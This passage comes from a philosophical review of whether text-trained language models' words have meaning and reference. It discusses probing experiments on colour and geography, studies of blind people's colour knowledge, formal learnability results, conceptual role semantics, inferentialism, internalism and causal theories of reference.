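Earlier studies had found such patterns on a smaller scale. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared text-trained models' vectors for colour words with a map of colours in which distance reflects how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded, more closely for warm colours than for cool ones. The addresses of colour words are therefore laid out somewhat like the colours, even if the address of "red" has no content, as Barenholtz maintains. This layout is hard to explain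 unless people's colour vision has affected how they write.

Knowing how colour words relate to one another does not identify which colour each word names. Similarly, someone with a street map that had no names on it would know how the streets connect, but could not find the station without first being shown a place or two. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested in 2022 whether a few such hints are enough for a language model. They gave models a small grid made of text, with examples of what counts as "left", and then asked about directions the examples had not covered, such as "right". They did the same with colours. Smaller models did poorly, but the largest version of GPT-3 could often extend the examples to new words. It seems to have learned from text how the directions relate to one another, and to have needed the examples only to connect them to the grid. Because the grid was also text,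 the experiment simulates connecting words to the world more than it achieves it.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark fed the names of real places to Llama 2, a text-only model, and fitted a formula much like Chen's to predict latitude and longitude from the model's internal vectors. The formula also worked for places that had not been used to fit it, and a similar one predicted when historical figures had lived. Texts often mention neighbouring towns together and give dates for famous people, so a model could learn this information from text. As with the ratings, the researchers supplied the true coordinates to fit the formula. The results show that the model's vectors contain geographical information in a simple form, but not whether the model uses it.

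In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues, including two of the researchers behind the Qwen3 experiment, proposed that these results are part of a general trend. They found that as language models and vision models become more capable, their patterns of similarity grow more alike, and they argued that both kinds of model are converging on a shared structure behind text and images. The overlap of neighbours was still only about 0.16 in their main comparison, so most neighbours differed. Wang and colleagues think such figures are too low, because Huh and colleagues took vectors from the caption alone, without letting the model continue it. The trend fits the common-cause objection to Barenholtz well. Photographs and captions resemble each other in structure because both depend on what was in front of the camera.

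### People blind from birth

People born blind also learn about colour from what others say. No other sense detects colour, so their knowledge of it is the closest human parallel to a model's knowledge of "red".

In 2019 the psychologists Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny compared 20 adults blind from birth with two groups of sighted adults. The participants ordered animals by size and sorted them by shape, skin texture and colour. Blind and sighted people largely agreed on size, shape and skin texture, but not on colour. Yet colour was the feature that sighted people found easiest to put into words, so blind people should have done best on it if they learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions such as "elephants are grey". The pattern of disagreements suggested that they instead worked out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. For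 instance, they thought bats had skin like other mammals and were shaped like birds.

A second study by Kim, Bedny and colleagues, in 2021, found the same mixture for colour itself. Blind adults had missed some individual facts but still understood why things have the colours they do. They were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. However, both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, but not two cars, and they gave similar explanations.

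Text-only models are trained on far more language than any person has heard, and can easily state that bananas are yellow. Blind people learn such facts from less language and rely more on inference, so their knowledge differs considerably from the models' fluency. Still, the studies of blind people show that people can learn a lot about the visible world without seeing it.

Blind people's knowledge of colour does not show that people could learn about colour without perceiving anything. A blind person can hold a banana while someone says that it is yellow, and so knows through touch which thing has the colour. Blind people can also feel shape and size. In the 1980s Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied a blind girl called Kelli, who reached upwards when told to "look up", whereas sighted children wearing blindfolds tilted their heads back. Kelli had connected "look" with her own way of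 exploring things, but a text-only model has no senses to connect the word with.

Few people would deny that someone blind from birth who says "stop signs are red" is saying something true about the colour of stop signs. If that is right, a person can refer to red without having seen it. Harnad can accept this, because the speaker can understand "red" through other words that are grounded in touch and hearing. The example refutes only a theory on which each word for a perceivable quality must be grounded in experience of that quality.

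### What assertions can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked what an ideal learner could recover from unlimited text, whereas experiments show what particular models have learned. They started with computer programs, which often include tests asserting that two expressions, such as 2 + 2 and 4, have the same value. These assertions are usually true because programmers want their tests to pass. Ordinary text offers similar clues, as in "This cat is the cat that Mary owns."

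Merrill and colleagues gave their learner a generous version of such clues. It can ask an all-knowing source, called an oracle, whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, as often as it likes. The learner must turn each expression e into a representation μ(e), and a second program δ, which cannot consult the oracle, must be able to tell from the representations whether the values are equal:

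value(e, κ) = value(e′, κ) if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′), κ) = 1

Here κ is the surrounding text. Their first theorem shows that a learner can always recover which expressions are equivalent in languages where an expression has the same value wherever it properly occurs, as in arithmetic without variables. The learner goes through the possible strings in a fixed order, shortest first, and asks the oracle whether each one has the same value as e. It stops at the first match and uses that string's position in the order as μ(e). The expressions "2 + 2" and "4" lead to the same string, so they receive the same number.

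The learner has then sorted the expressions correctly without finding out what any of them stands for. It knows that "2 + 2" and "4" share a value, but not whether that value is a number or a fruit. Merrill and colleagues say that if knowing a meaning requires picking out an object in the world, a system without grounding fails by definition. Their theorems are about whether such a system can at least reproduce the relations among meanings.

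The second theorem is about languages in which an expression's value depends on its context. In one family of programming languages, each language has a hidden number M, which may be infinite. A program in any of them sets a number n and then tests whether n is less than M. The learner must work out when this test has the same value as "True".

Suppose M is infinite, so that the test always comes out true. The learner can ask only finitely many questions before it settles on its representations. Say the largest n it asks about is 1,000. If M had been 1,001, the oracle would have given the same answers, so the learner would have settled on the same representations. But when n is 5,000, the test is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001, so the learner must be wrong about one of the two languages. Asking more questions does not help, because any finite list of questions has a largest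 n.

The standard is strict because the learner must be right in every context in every language of the family. If n had an upper limit, the learner could find M quickly by repeatedly halving the range. Merrill and colleagues stress that they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold. The theorem also does not show that the learner fails because it lacks perception. A person who ran the program for a thousand values of n would have the same problem, and one sentence stating M would solve it for both.

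Real models show a similar difference. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) describes models trained only on expressions from an artificial logical language. When each expression had the same value in every context, the models could reliably judge whether two expressions had equal values. When the researchers removed this property without changing the rest of the language, the models did substantially worse. English has many expressions, such as "it" and "my mother", whose reference depends on context, although the surrounding text often makes clear who or what they refer to.

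Text may also reveal which sentences follow from which. Someone who has just said "I have two cats" will rarely add "I have a cat", because the first sentence entails the second and the addition tells the listener nothing. Low probability might then be a sign of entailment. Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tested a formula based on this idea:

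E(x, y) = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

Here p(x, y) is the probability that a text consists of sentence x followed by sentence y, and "end" marks the end of a text. The formula roughly compares how likely y is after x with how likely y is after itself. If y is as redundant after x as after itself, the score is close to zero, and x should entail y.

The test used probabilities from models ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2, and several collections of sentence pairs that people had labelled. The scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and generally did so better in models that predicted text better. But on the broad collections, the relationship between the scores and entailment was the reverse of what the theory predicted, because entailed sentences were more likely than it predicted. People repeat themselves, for example to sum up or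 explain. Between 0.24% and 1.88% of the sentences sampled from sources such as Wikipedia and news reports followed from the five sentences before them. Speakers who never wasted words would produce such sentences well under 0.01% of the time.

Predicting text teaches a model something about entailment, which is a relation between truth conditions. But the researchers needed labelled examples to discover which direction of the score indicated entailment, and the original direction worked better for sentences with "and" and "or". A learner could also get every entailment right without knowing what the names stand for. For example, "Peano was Italian" entails "Someone was Italian" whoever Peano was.

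A newer result concerns what a speaker means on a particular occasion, which is the kind of meaning the octopus was supposed to miss. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, divide the uncertainty that remains about a speaker's meaning M once someone has the utterance U:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

C is the context, H measures uncertainty, and the last term is the amount that the context would clear up. If there are finitely many possible meanings, the probability p of recovering the right one from the utterance alone has a limit:

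p ≤ 1 − (H(M | U) − H₂(p)) / log(|M| − 1)

Here |M| is the number of possible meanings, and H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right. The limit applies to any system, however much text it has learned from.

Mandarin speakers often leave out a pronoun when the situation makes it obvious, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" Cheng and Cotterell took about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, a fifth of which had a missing pronoun, and calculated that nobody could identify the pronoun from the line alone more than about 93% of the time. Copying the pronoun when it was there and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85% of the time, and programs that used the internal vectors of six models did little better. In a second test, one person saw three patches of colour and described one to a partner, for example as "darkish red". Again, accuracy in identifying the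 intended colour from a model's vectors never exceeded the calculated limit.

The paper's title claims more than its mathematics shows. The context C includes the earlier conversation as well as the physical surroundings, and a language model normally has the earlier conversation. Three of the six models had also learned from images, but this did not help because nobody showed them the scene. The result limits how much anyone can recover from a single line. A Mandarin speaker who read the subtitles one at a time in random order would face the same limit, but would still know what the words for "you" and "chewing gum" mean.

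## Whether meaning needs reference at all

The ideal learner that Merrill and colleagues described can learn that "2 + 2" and "4" have the same value without learning what that value is. Whether it has missed the meaning of "4" depends on whether meaning includes reference. Conceptual role theorists, followers of Wittgenstein and followers of the linguist Noam Chomsky all give reference a smaller part than Frege or Putnam did, and each group might explain competence with words without asking what they stand for. Not all of them go as far as Barenholtz, who concludes that words do not refer.

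### Meaning as a role in thought

According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its role in a person's thinking. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* gives a simplified example: to have the concept *vixen* is to be prepared to infer "x is a vixen" from "x is a female fox", and then "x is a mammal" from "x is a vixen". In *Semantics, conceptual role*, the philosopher Ned Block (1998) says this role covers perception and decisions as well as inference. It also includes the effects a thought would have in other circumstances. Some effects don't count, so if happy thoughts strengthen the immune system, that effect isn't part of their meaning.

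Block's best examples come from science. Students of Newtonian mechanics cannot learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" one at a time from definitions in everyday words, because there are no such definitions. They learn the words together by solving problems with them. Similarly, a modern chemist who wants to know what eighteenth-century phlogiston theorists meant by "principle" has to learn to reason somewhat as they did. Phlogiston does not exist, so the chemist cannot learn the theory's vocabulary by examining a sample.

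Block offers this as an account of what gives words and thoughts their meanings, which makes it a metasemantic theory. It does not compete directly with the derivations of truth conditions that Davidson and Montague had in mind. For example, "Peano" could refer to Peano partly because of the role the name plays in people's thinking.

Conceptual role theorists disagree about how far a concept's role extends. Block calls a role "short-arm" if it stops at the sense organs and muscles, and "long-arm" if it reaches things outside the body. Gilbert Harman, quoted in the University of Hong Kong's *Excerpts of articles on conceptual role semantics*, held that roles are long-arm and involve "relations to things in the world, including things in the past and future". On his view, the concept of green involves seeing green things, as well as inferring that a green fruit may be unripe and that a green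 patch is not also red. A text-only model could learn these inferences, but it would lack much of the role Harman described.

### Postage stamps and projections

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, applied the theory to language models in reply to Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment. Their main example is the postage stamp. A country could make its stamps out of clear glass or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use pheromones as stamps. These would all be stamps, roughly because people (or ants) pay for them and attach them to letters for delivery. Nobody who knows the word has considered all these possibilities, so Piantadosi and Hill conclude that reference cannot determine the concept. They think the concept's links to payment, letters and delivery determine it. When credit cards appeared, people knew right away that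 they could buy stamps with them.

This is a convincing argument against the idea that people learn a word by memorising the things it applies to, but few referential theorists believe that. For Montague, the meaning of "stamp" is a function that picks out the stamps in every possible situation, including the one with the ants, and a person can grasp a function without going through all its values. Piantadosi and Hill also say that someone who knows the right relations among concepts can use them to determine what the word refers to, which is much the same as what Frege said about sense.

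They borrow another example from Block, the equation f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without quite defining any of them. Most people can't say what force and mass ultimately are, but their thoughts about the equation still have meaning. Referential theorists can accept this. Russell could say that people think of force and mass by description, which is how he thought they think of Bismarck. Putnam held that people can refer to gold or elms while knowing very little about them.

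Piantadosi and Hill expect text to reveal conceptual roles because people produced the text by using their concepts. They call it a "low-dimensional projection" of that use. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon because gravity produced those movements. In 1980 Norman Packard and colleagues showed that it is sometimes possible to reconstruct the geometry of a system that varies in several dimensions from measurements of only one. One way to do this is to combine each measurement with a few earlier ones into a single point

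(x(t), x(t − τ), x(t − 2τ))

and plot the points for successive times t, where τ is a fixed delay. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It had never seen a zinc ion, yet it often arranged the parts of a protein correctly around the place where one belongs.

These comparisons make it plausible that text contains more than it seems to, and the experiments on colours and maps support that. But a recovered structure, like the street map with no names on it, doesn't identify what it represents. The plotted points might have the same shape whether the measurements came from a fluid or an electrical circuit.

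Despite their title, Piantadosi and Hill give reference a role in meaning, and they distance themselves from the more radical views they find in Wittgenstein and Quine. They treat reference as "just one (optional) aspect of a word's full conceptual role". Like colour, it matters for some concepts and not for others. On this view, the octopus knows part of the meaning of "coconut" but lacks other parts, such as what a coconut looks like. Harnad could agree that something is missing, but he would deny that what remains amounts to understanding. The view does not support Barenholtz's stronger conclusion, because a word that has reference as one aspect of its meaning does refer.

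Their account of "water" is less convincing. They say that the word already had some meaning before anyone knew about H2O, which is surely right, but also that people revised its reference when they discovered H2O. Putnam held that "water" had referred to H2O all along. If the reference had changed, it would be hard to explain why the chemists had learned something about water rather than started talking about something else.

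Floridi and colleagues object that human conceptual roles depend on sensory experience and on shared standards of correct use, so a model with the same formal pattern might not have the same meanings. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that Block's original theory required roles to connect sensory input with behaviour, and that language models have neither in any straightforward sense. They also ask whether learned correlations between words amount to inferences or only imitate them. On this last question, Piantadosi and Hill reasonably argue that one has to look at how a model's internal states affect one another, since its training objective does not settle the matter.

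### The AND-gate

Logical words should be the easiest case for conceptual role semantics, since nobody expects to find an object called "and". Many of its supporters think that a person means conjunction by "and" if they are disposed to follow two rules:

- Introduction: from A and B taken separately, infer "A and B".
- Elimination: from "A and B", infer A, and likewise infer B.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, grant this for the sake of argument. They also grant that a model's output conforms to both rules, but they deny that its word "and" means conjunction. Their reason is that an electronic component called an AND-gate has the same structure:

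| Input A | Input B | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

A table that gives 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise, is the truth table for "and" if 1 stands for "true" and 0 for "false". But 1 and 0 could also stand for high and low voltage, or for a bright lamp and a dim one, and then the table has nothing to do with truth. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that the pattern amounts to conjunction only if whatever replaces A and B already expresses propositions. They argue separately that a language model's sentences don't express propositions, because the model lacks the necessary intentions.

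The table does not even distinguish "and" from "or". If 1 stands for "false" and 0 for "true", the output is false only when both inputs are false, which is how "or" works. Piantadosi and Hill's equation, f = m·a, has the same problem. The law that relates voltage to current and resistance, V = I·R, has the same form, so someone who knew only the form would not know whether the subject was motion or electricity.

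A conceptual role theorist can reply that the rules are about inference, and a gate does not infer. On Harman's account, a concept of conjunction combines two thoughts into a third, and a thinker who accepts the two is strongly disposed to accept the third, and vice versa. Accepting a thought also affects behaviour, so someone who accepts "It is raining and the shop is shut" will not set out for the shop. The reply also deals with "or", because accepting "A or B" does not dispose anyone to accept A. Piantadosi and Hill likewise say that a symbol means conjunction only if it interacts in the right way with others, such as symbols for "true" and "false". The gate has a small part of the role, and the theory does not imply that this part is enough to mean conjunction.

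Hattiangadi and Schoubye could answer that more symbols only make a larger pattern, which might also fit something else. This is a serious problem for a short-arm theory of a text-only model, which must explain why the pattern is about rain and shops rather than another subject with the same structure. The problem is less serious for Harman, because a circuit that neither responds to rain nor keeps anyone at home does not share the long-arm role. It may also matter less for "and" than for "rain", since people can use "and" to join sentences about anything. The AND-gate therefore shows that the two rules are not sufficient by themselves. The conclusion that a model's "and" is meaningless depends on the separate argument about intentions.

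Even if the theory fully explained the meaning of "and", it would still have most of language left to explain. In an encyclopedia entry that the University of Hong Kong page also excerpts, Block raises the worry that logical words are a poor model for other words, because picking out things in the world is one of the most important features of concepts.

### Use, and answering for what one says

Wittgenstein suggested that for many words, though not all, the meaning is its use in the language. Language models seem to fit this idea, since they learn from an enormous record of use. In *Against AI Understanding and Sentience*, Durt, Fuchs and Froese (2023) agree that much of meaning lies in common patterns of use, and they think this is why models can reproduce it, but they regard written words as only part of language use. When Wittgenstein's shopkeeper reads "five red apples", he uses the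 words partly by taking five apples out of a drawer.

A record of use also does not show which uses are correct. Block describes a puzzle that Kripke developed from Wittgenstein's remarks on following rules. Suppose someone writes that 57 + 65 = 5. They may have added wrongly, or they may have correctly applied a different operation, which they call "+" and which matches addition except in this case, where it gives 5. Wittgenstein's followers often conclude that nothing about a person in isolation makes an answer right or wrong, and that the standard comes from a practice in which people correct one another.

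The American philosopher Robert Brandom developed this idea into a theory called inferentialism. In his view, someone who asserts something takes on a commitment that others may challenge. Someone who says the apples are ripe is committed to their being ready to eat, and must give a reason to anyone who doubts the claim. Speakers keep track of what each of them is committed to and entitled to say, which Brandom calls scorekeeping. He holds that a sentence gets its meaning from its place in this practice.

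Brandom keeps reference but reverses the usual order of explanation, so that an expression's inferential role explains what it represents. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) mentions two of the notions he uses, substitution and anaphora. In substitution, speakers replace one expression in a sentence with another. In anaphora, an expression gets its reference from an earlier one, as "that book" does in "I am reading *Introduction to Inferentialism*, and that book is already out of stock".

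The same paper observes that text-only models may best fit what Brandom calls hyper-inferentialism, which leaves perception out of the inferences that give words meaning. Brandom does not accept this version of the theory. He holds "strong inferentialism", which can include perception, so that seeing a red apple can entitle someone to say that it is red.

It is also doubtful that a model can undertake commitments. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that when people converse with language models, only the people judge what is correct and are accountable for the consequences. The model's output has no standing until someone takes it up. For example, if an airline's chatbot promises a refund, the airline has to pay it.

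Leighton's *Do LLMs Speak?* asks whether a model has said something when it answers "The capital of France is Paris". A natural objection is that a good model will also deny that Lyon is the capital, give reasons if a user asks for them, and withdraw a statement that turns out to be wrong, which looks much like scorekeeping. Fenoglio replies that no behaviour can settle the question, because undertaking a commitment requires a position in a practice where others can challenge and sanction the speaker. A more capable model would still lack that position, though Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could provide it.

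The reply oddly implies that if a new law made models liable for false statements, their sentences might begin to express commitments even though the models used words exactly as before. Similarly, a person's signature can become binding on their eighteenth birthday even though they sign the same way, but what the contract is about does not change. This suggests that a speaker's standing explains who must answer for a statement better than it explains what the statement is about.

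If Fenoglio is right, an inferentialist cannot use language models as examples of meaning without reference, because the models do not fully participate in the practice that gives sentences meaning. Their fluent text would then be something people can use when they exchange reasons with each other, much as they use a thermometer reading.

### Internalism

Chomsky and his followers study language as a system in an individual's head. In their view, a public language like English is at most a projection from many such systems, and looking for a relation between its words and the world is a mistake. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, use this semantic internalism against Mandelkern and Linzen's argument that models' words may refer. They repeat P. F. Strawson's 1950 point that people, not words, refer. "Lion" refers to nothing by itself, though a speaker can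 use "that lion" to refer to a particular animal. They think a word is more like an instruction to the brain systems for thought and planning, and that people understand each other because their individual systems overlap enough.

Baggio and Murphy accept that causal histories may work for names like "Peano", but they ask what "democracy" or "mathematics" could lead back to. Words like "here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom the speaker has in mind, and a model has no suitable location or intentions. They also describe an event in which John and James hunt each other. They consider both of these sentences accurate:

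- John chased James athletically but not skilfully.
- James chased John unathletically but skilfully.

Since no single event can be both skilful and not skilful, they conclude that the sentences reflect how people think rather than how events are. This conclusion is hasty, because a referential theorist can say that there were two chases, one by each man, and each sentence describes a different one.

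A larger problem for internalism is that people still refer to things. If a speaker uses "that lion" to refer to a particular lion, the state of that lion determines whether "That lion is asleep" is true, whatever the speaker and hearer have in their heads. Baggio and Murphy prefer to say that Luke's message about Peano is false according to our internal models of the world. But if everyone came to believe that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, the message would still be false.

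They recognise that this matters for language models. If a model writes in a biography that Peano taught in Bologna, they want people to be able to call the sentence false, not just false under some reader's interpretation. They tentatively suggest treating the characters a chatbot plays, instead of the model itself, as members of the linguistic community. This would allow something like reference in the cases where people most need to check a model's claims.

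Baggio and Murphy deny that words refer, for reasons from linguistics that predate language models. They also think internalism does not fit current models, because the models lack the cognitive systems that give words their meaning in people. So they agree with Barenholtz that words do not refer, but they would reject the models as evidence for that view.

### When no two networks are the same

If the meaning of "apple" is its whole role in someone's thinking, a cider maker and a child mean different things by it. Learning a new fact about apples could then change the meaning of "apple" and of every word connected with it. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that a theory with this result cannot explain how people communicate.

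*Holism, Mental and Semantic* (Block, 1996) contrasts holism, the view that a whole web of beliefs determines each meaning, with molecularism, the view that a small part of the web is enough. A molecularist might say that "chase" means "try to catch" and ignore everything else people believe about chasing. It is difficult to say which connections belong to the meaning. Quine had argued that no scientifically respectable line separates truths that hold because of meaning from ordinary truths about the world. Block thinks the theory can avoid relying on that line, for instance by selecting the rules that explain a speaker's other uses of the word. It could also require only that people's meanings be similar.

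Word vectors can be used to measure how similar words are. Grindrod, Porter and Hansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics, Holism, and the Instability of Meaning*, computed vectors from Gertrude Stein's novel *The Making of Americans*, which has about 522,000 words. They then added a Hemingway story of just under 1,500 words and computed the vectors again. The similarity of "know" to "understand" changed from 0.95231 to 0.95284, and its similarity to other words also shifted slightly, but its nine nearest neighbours and their order stayed the same. "Glass" changed much more, because Stein had used it only twice and Hemingway used it five times in a story set in a café. Its nearest neighbours included "chandeliers" and "prisms" before the story was added, and "saucer" and "waiter" afterwards.

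A larger test gave a similar result. Grindrod and colleagues added the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with about 21 million words, to 143 million words of Wikipedia articles. The neighbours of "can" barely changed, while those of "atomism" changed noticeably. Grindrod and colleagues argue that a word's meaning lies in its relations to nearby words, not in its exact position, and that these relations are stable enough for communication.

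The experiments are a good answer to the fear that any change alters every meaning beyond recognition. They are weaker evidence about communication, because two people's experiences of language differ much more than a novel with a short story added differs from the novel alone. Grindrod and colleagues suggest that communication can succeed to different degrees. In their example, someone says that they like peas and then finds that the cook has used marrowfat peas, which they dislike. The speaker's and the cook's networks may differ in many ways, but the misunderstanding arises because they apply "peas" to different things.

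Fodor and Lepore also argued that roles do not combine as meanings should. Someone may think that rattling snakes are especially dangerous, and so infer "This is dangerous" from "This is a rattling snake". That inference may not follow from what they infer from "This is rattling" and "This is a snake" separately. A theory that counts every inference as part of meaning therefore cannot always derive the meaning of a phrase from the meanings of its words. Truth-conditional theories can derive the meaning of "Peano was Italian" in this way. Block replies that only some inferences belong to the meaning, which again requires the theorist to say which ones.

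### Truth, error and two-factor theories

A person who mistakes coyotes for dogs has a concept of *dog* that coyotes sometimes trigger. If the concept's actual role fixes its meaning, it is hard to see why this is a mistake rather than a correct use of a concept that covers both animals. One suggestion is to count the person's dispositions to correct earlier answers as part of that role. Critics respond that two people could share all these dispositions and still mean different things by "+". An inferentialist can appeal to correction by other people, but a whole community can be wrong, as astronomers were about the supposed planet Vulcan.

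A theorist could try to avoid the problem with a deflationary account of truth, on which for "The apples are in the cellar" to be true is just for the apples to be in the cellar. On the same account, all there is to say about the reference of "Peano" is that "Peano" refers to Peano. The theorist can then call sentences true or false without a theory of how words connect to things, and can even explain successful actions one at a time. For example, if Ann believes that the apples are in the cellar, and they are, she will find them when she goes there.

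These explanations work for words that the theorist already understands. They do not help with Barenholtz's clay tablets, because repeating a sign does not reveal what it refers to. A language model raises a similar problem, since the deflationist must first decide whether the model's word "Peano" is the same word as ours.

Fodor compared a purely computational version of conceptual role semantics to a theory on which the meaning of "Napoleon won at Waterloo" is a set of directions to a library book that contains those words. Following the directions leads only to more words, not to Napoleon. Harman can reply that long-arm conceptual roles include causes and effects in the world. Others add reference as a second factor in meaning, alongside conceptual role.

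Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, explains the two factors with the sentences "I am in danger of being run over" and "Ned Block is in danger of being run over". When Block says them, both attribute the same property to the same man, so they share a wide meaning, which includes who or what the words refer to. But if he has forgotten who he is, only believing the first is likely to make him jump out of the way. Other people who believe the first sentence will jump too, although each is thinking about a different person. Their beliefs share a narrow meaning, which is in the head and explains behaviour better than wide meaning does.

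Twin Earth shows why Block thinks narrow meaning is not enough. He imagines a teenager on each planet who believes "Michael Jackson struts". The two teenagers are exact duplicates, but the singer on Twin Earth cannot strut and uses a stuntman. One belief is true and the other false, so something outside their heads must make the difference. Block treats narrow meaning as determining a function from contexts to referents. If n is the function for "water", then

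n(Earth) = H2O and n(Twin Earth) = XYZ

The two Oscars have the same function but live in different contexts, so their words refer to different liquids.

The second factor also helps explain how people with very different experiences can mean the same thing. Fodor objected that conceptual role semantics could not explain how Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from an early age, could mean the same as other people by "Water tastes great". In a two-factor theory, she and other people can mean the same in one respect because they are talking about the same stuff, even though sight and sound play no part in her thoughts about it.

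Fodor and Lepore asked what holds the two factors together, and why a sentence could not have the conceptual role of "Water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both conceptual roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they count both as meaning. His reply is fair, but it leaves the question unanswered. Someone who shows that a text-only model has learned the right role for "water" therefore still needs a reason to think that the word is about water.

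The division also helps show what a model's competence can explain. Suppose a visitor to New York asks a chatbot how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, and it recommends the F train from Roosevelt Avenue to West 4th Street. Relations among words may explain why the model produces this answer, and the visitor's own concepts explain why she boards the F train. To explain why she arrives, we also have to mention the stations and which names people use for them.

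## Whether models' words inherit reference from human speakers

When a chatbot directs a visitor to West 4th Street, it uses New Yorkers' name for a station. The model has never been there, but the people who wrote its training text used the name for that station, and perhaps the model's word refers to the station because theirs did. If so, the model's words refer in much the same way as most people's words for distant places and dead mathematicians. The case for this view relies on Kripke and Putnam's accounts of reference, and so depends very little on what the model knows or can do.

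### From Luke to the language model

Mandelkern and Linzen reject the argument that a text-only model's words cannot refer. Its premises are that the model receives only form, meaning the arrangement of symbols, and that form does not determine what an expression stands for. They agree that form does not determine reference, but they deny that the model receives only form.

The ants' trail and Luke's text message have the same shape, but only the message is about Peano. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, since all he has read about Peano is one sentence that wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof. Luke may also assume that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano", but he would still be talking about Peano if they had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel" and the familiar names had come later. The remaining difference is that Luke got the name from the article, whose author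 got it from other people, in a chain that goes back to Peano. No such chain connects the ants' trail to anyone.

Suppose a model trains on the same article and writes that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. If Luke differed from the ants in knowledge or experience, the model would be like the ants. But if he differs because his words have a history, the model's ignorance doesn't prevent its words from referring, because its inputs are also "forms with particular histories of referential use". Neither Luke nor the model can inspect that history, and Luke is mistaken about part of it.

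Mandelkern and Linzen argue against a popular argument that models' words do not refer, but they do not claim to have shown that the words do refer. They say the real question is whether the right kind of chain connects a model's "Peano" to Peano. They leave open whether a model belongs to a community of speakers, though they count chatbots' apparently ordinary conversation as some initial evidence that it does. Membership may also require drawing some of the usual inferences, such as from "This is an elm" to "This is a tree", but connections between words should be the easiest thing for a model to learn.

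Mandelkern and Linzen also leave open whether the model needs an intention. They reject the demanding view that speakers must intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs, since that would make Luke refer to Gödel. A weaker requirement is more plausible, perhaps that Luke must intend, without ever thinking about it, to use the name as his community does. Children can do this and ants can't, but Mandelkern and Linzen are unsure whether models can. Someone might argue that any intention requires consciousness or goals of one's own, and that models have neither. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only that nobody hold a model to a higher standard than a child.

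Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows text and responds to his brainwaves. He gradually learns to send messages like "Get me out of here!" and even the sentence about Peano. Most people would presumably say that Izzy has joined our speech community and can refer to Peano, though he is far more isolated than someone born blind. But Izzy has a human brain, and he wants to get out. A sceptic can say that he refers because he has intentions, and that a model does not because it has none. The example is good evidence that isolation does not prevent reference, but it doesn't answer the sceptic's point about intentions.

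### Kripke's requirement and a substitute for it

Ostertag thinks that Kripke's theory counts against models inheriting reference. Kripke required an intention at each link of the chain, so someone who calls an aardvark "Napoleon" is not talking about the emperor. A model without intentions would break the chain. Ostertag accepts that models' words could in principle refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference did not need them, but he doubts that either condition holds.

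Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that models' words can refer even if models have no mental states at all, which he assumes for the sake of argument. He imagines Martha, who went to live with an isolated tribe years ago and first hears of Barack Obama from a conspiracy theorist who says that Obama was not born in the United States. She can now talk about Obama, even though all she has heard about him is false. When she uses his name later, she probably does so automatically. Koch thinks that for these later uses to refer to Obama, it is enough that she does not intend to use the name differently. A model without intentions trivially meets this condition.

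Learning the name takes more, because something has to make Martha's future use continue the use she heard. In people, the intention to keep the same reference does this. Koch argues that training does it in a model, because developers build models to apply words as the training text does. Kripke needed the intention to exclude cases like someone hearing the name "Napoleon" and giving it to a pet aardvark. A system that cannot give a name a new referent on its own does not need that intention.

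In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green objects to both steps of Koch's argument. If a speaker mentioned Obama several times and then said she had not intended to refer to anyone, we would doubt that she had been talking about him, even though she had no conflicting intention. Green thinks Koch overlooks the implicit intentions with which people walk, eat and speak. Green also doubts that models use words "in just the same way" as the texts they learn from. People use words to describe a beach ball in front of them, to apologise and to warn, and models may not be able to do any of these.

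The second objection is weak, because Koch only needs the model to keep a name attached to the same bearer. A bigger problem for him is that models can depart from the usage in their training text. If a user tells a chatbot that her aardvark is called Napoleon and asks for a birthday poem, "Napoleon" in the poem will refer to the aardvark. Koch could reply that the model is still following someone's use, since he allows that a chatbot can pick up a name from a message. That seems right, but then the mechanism has to follow whichever earlier use is relevant, and pre-training alone does not guarantee that. The reply fails, however, if the user asks the model to choose the aardvark's name, because no one has used that name for the aardvark before.

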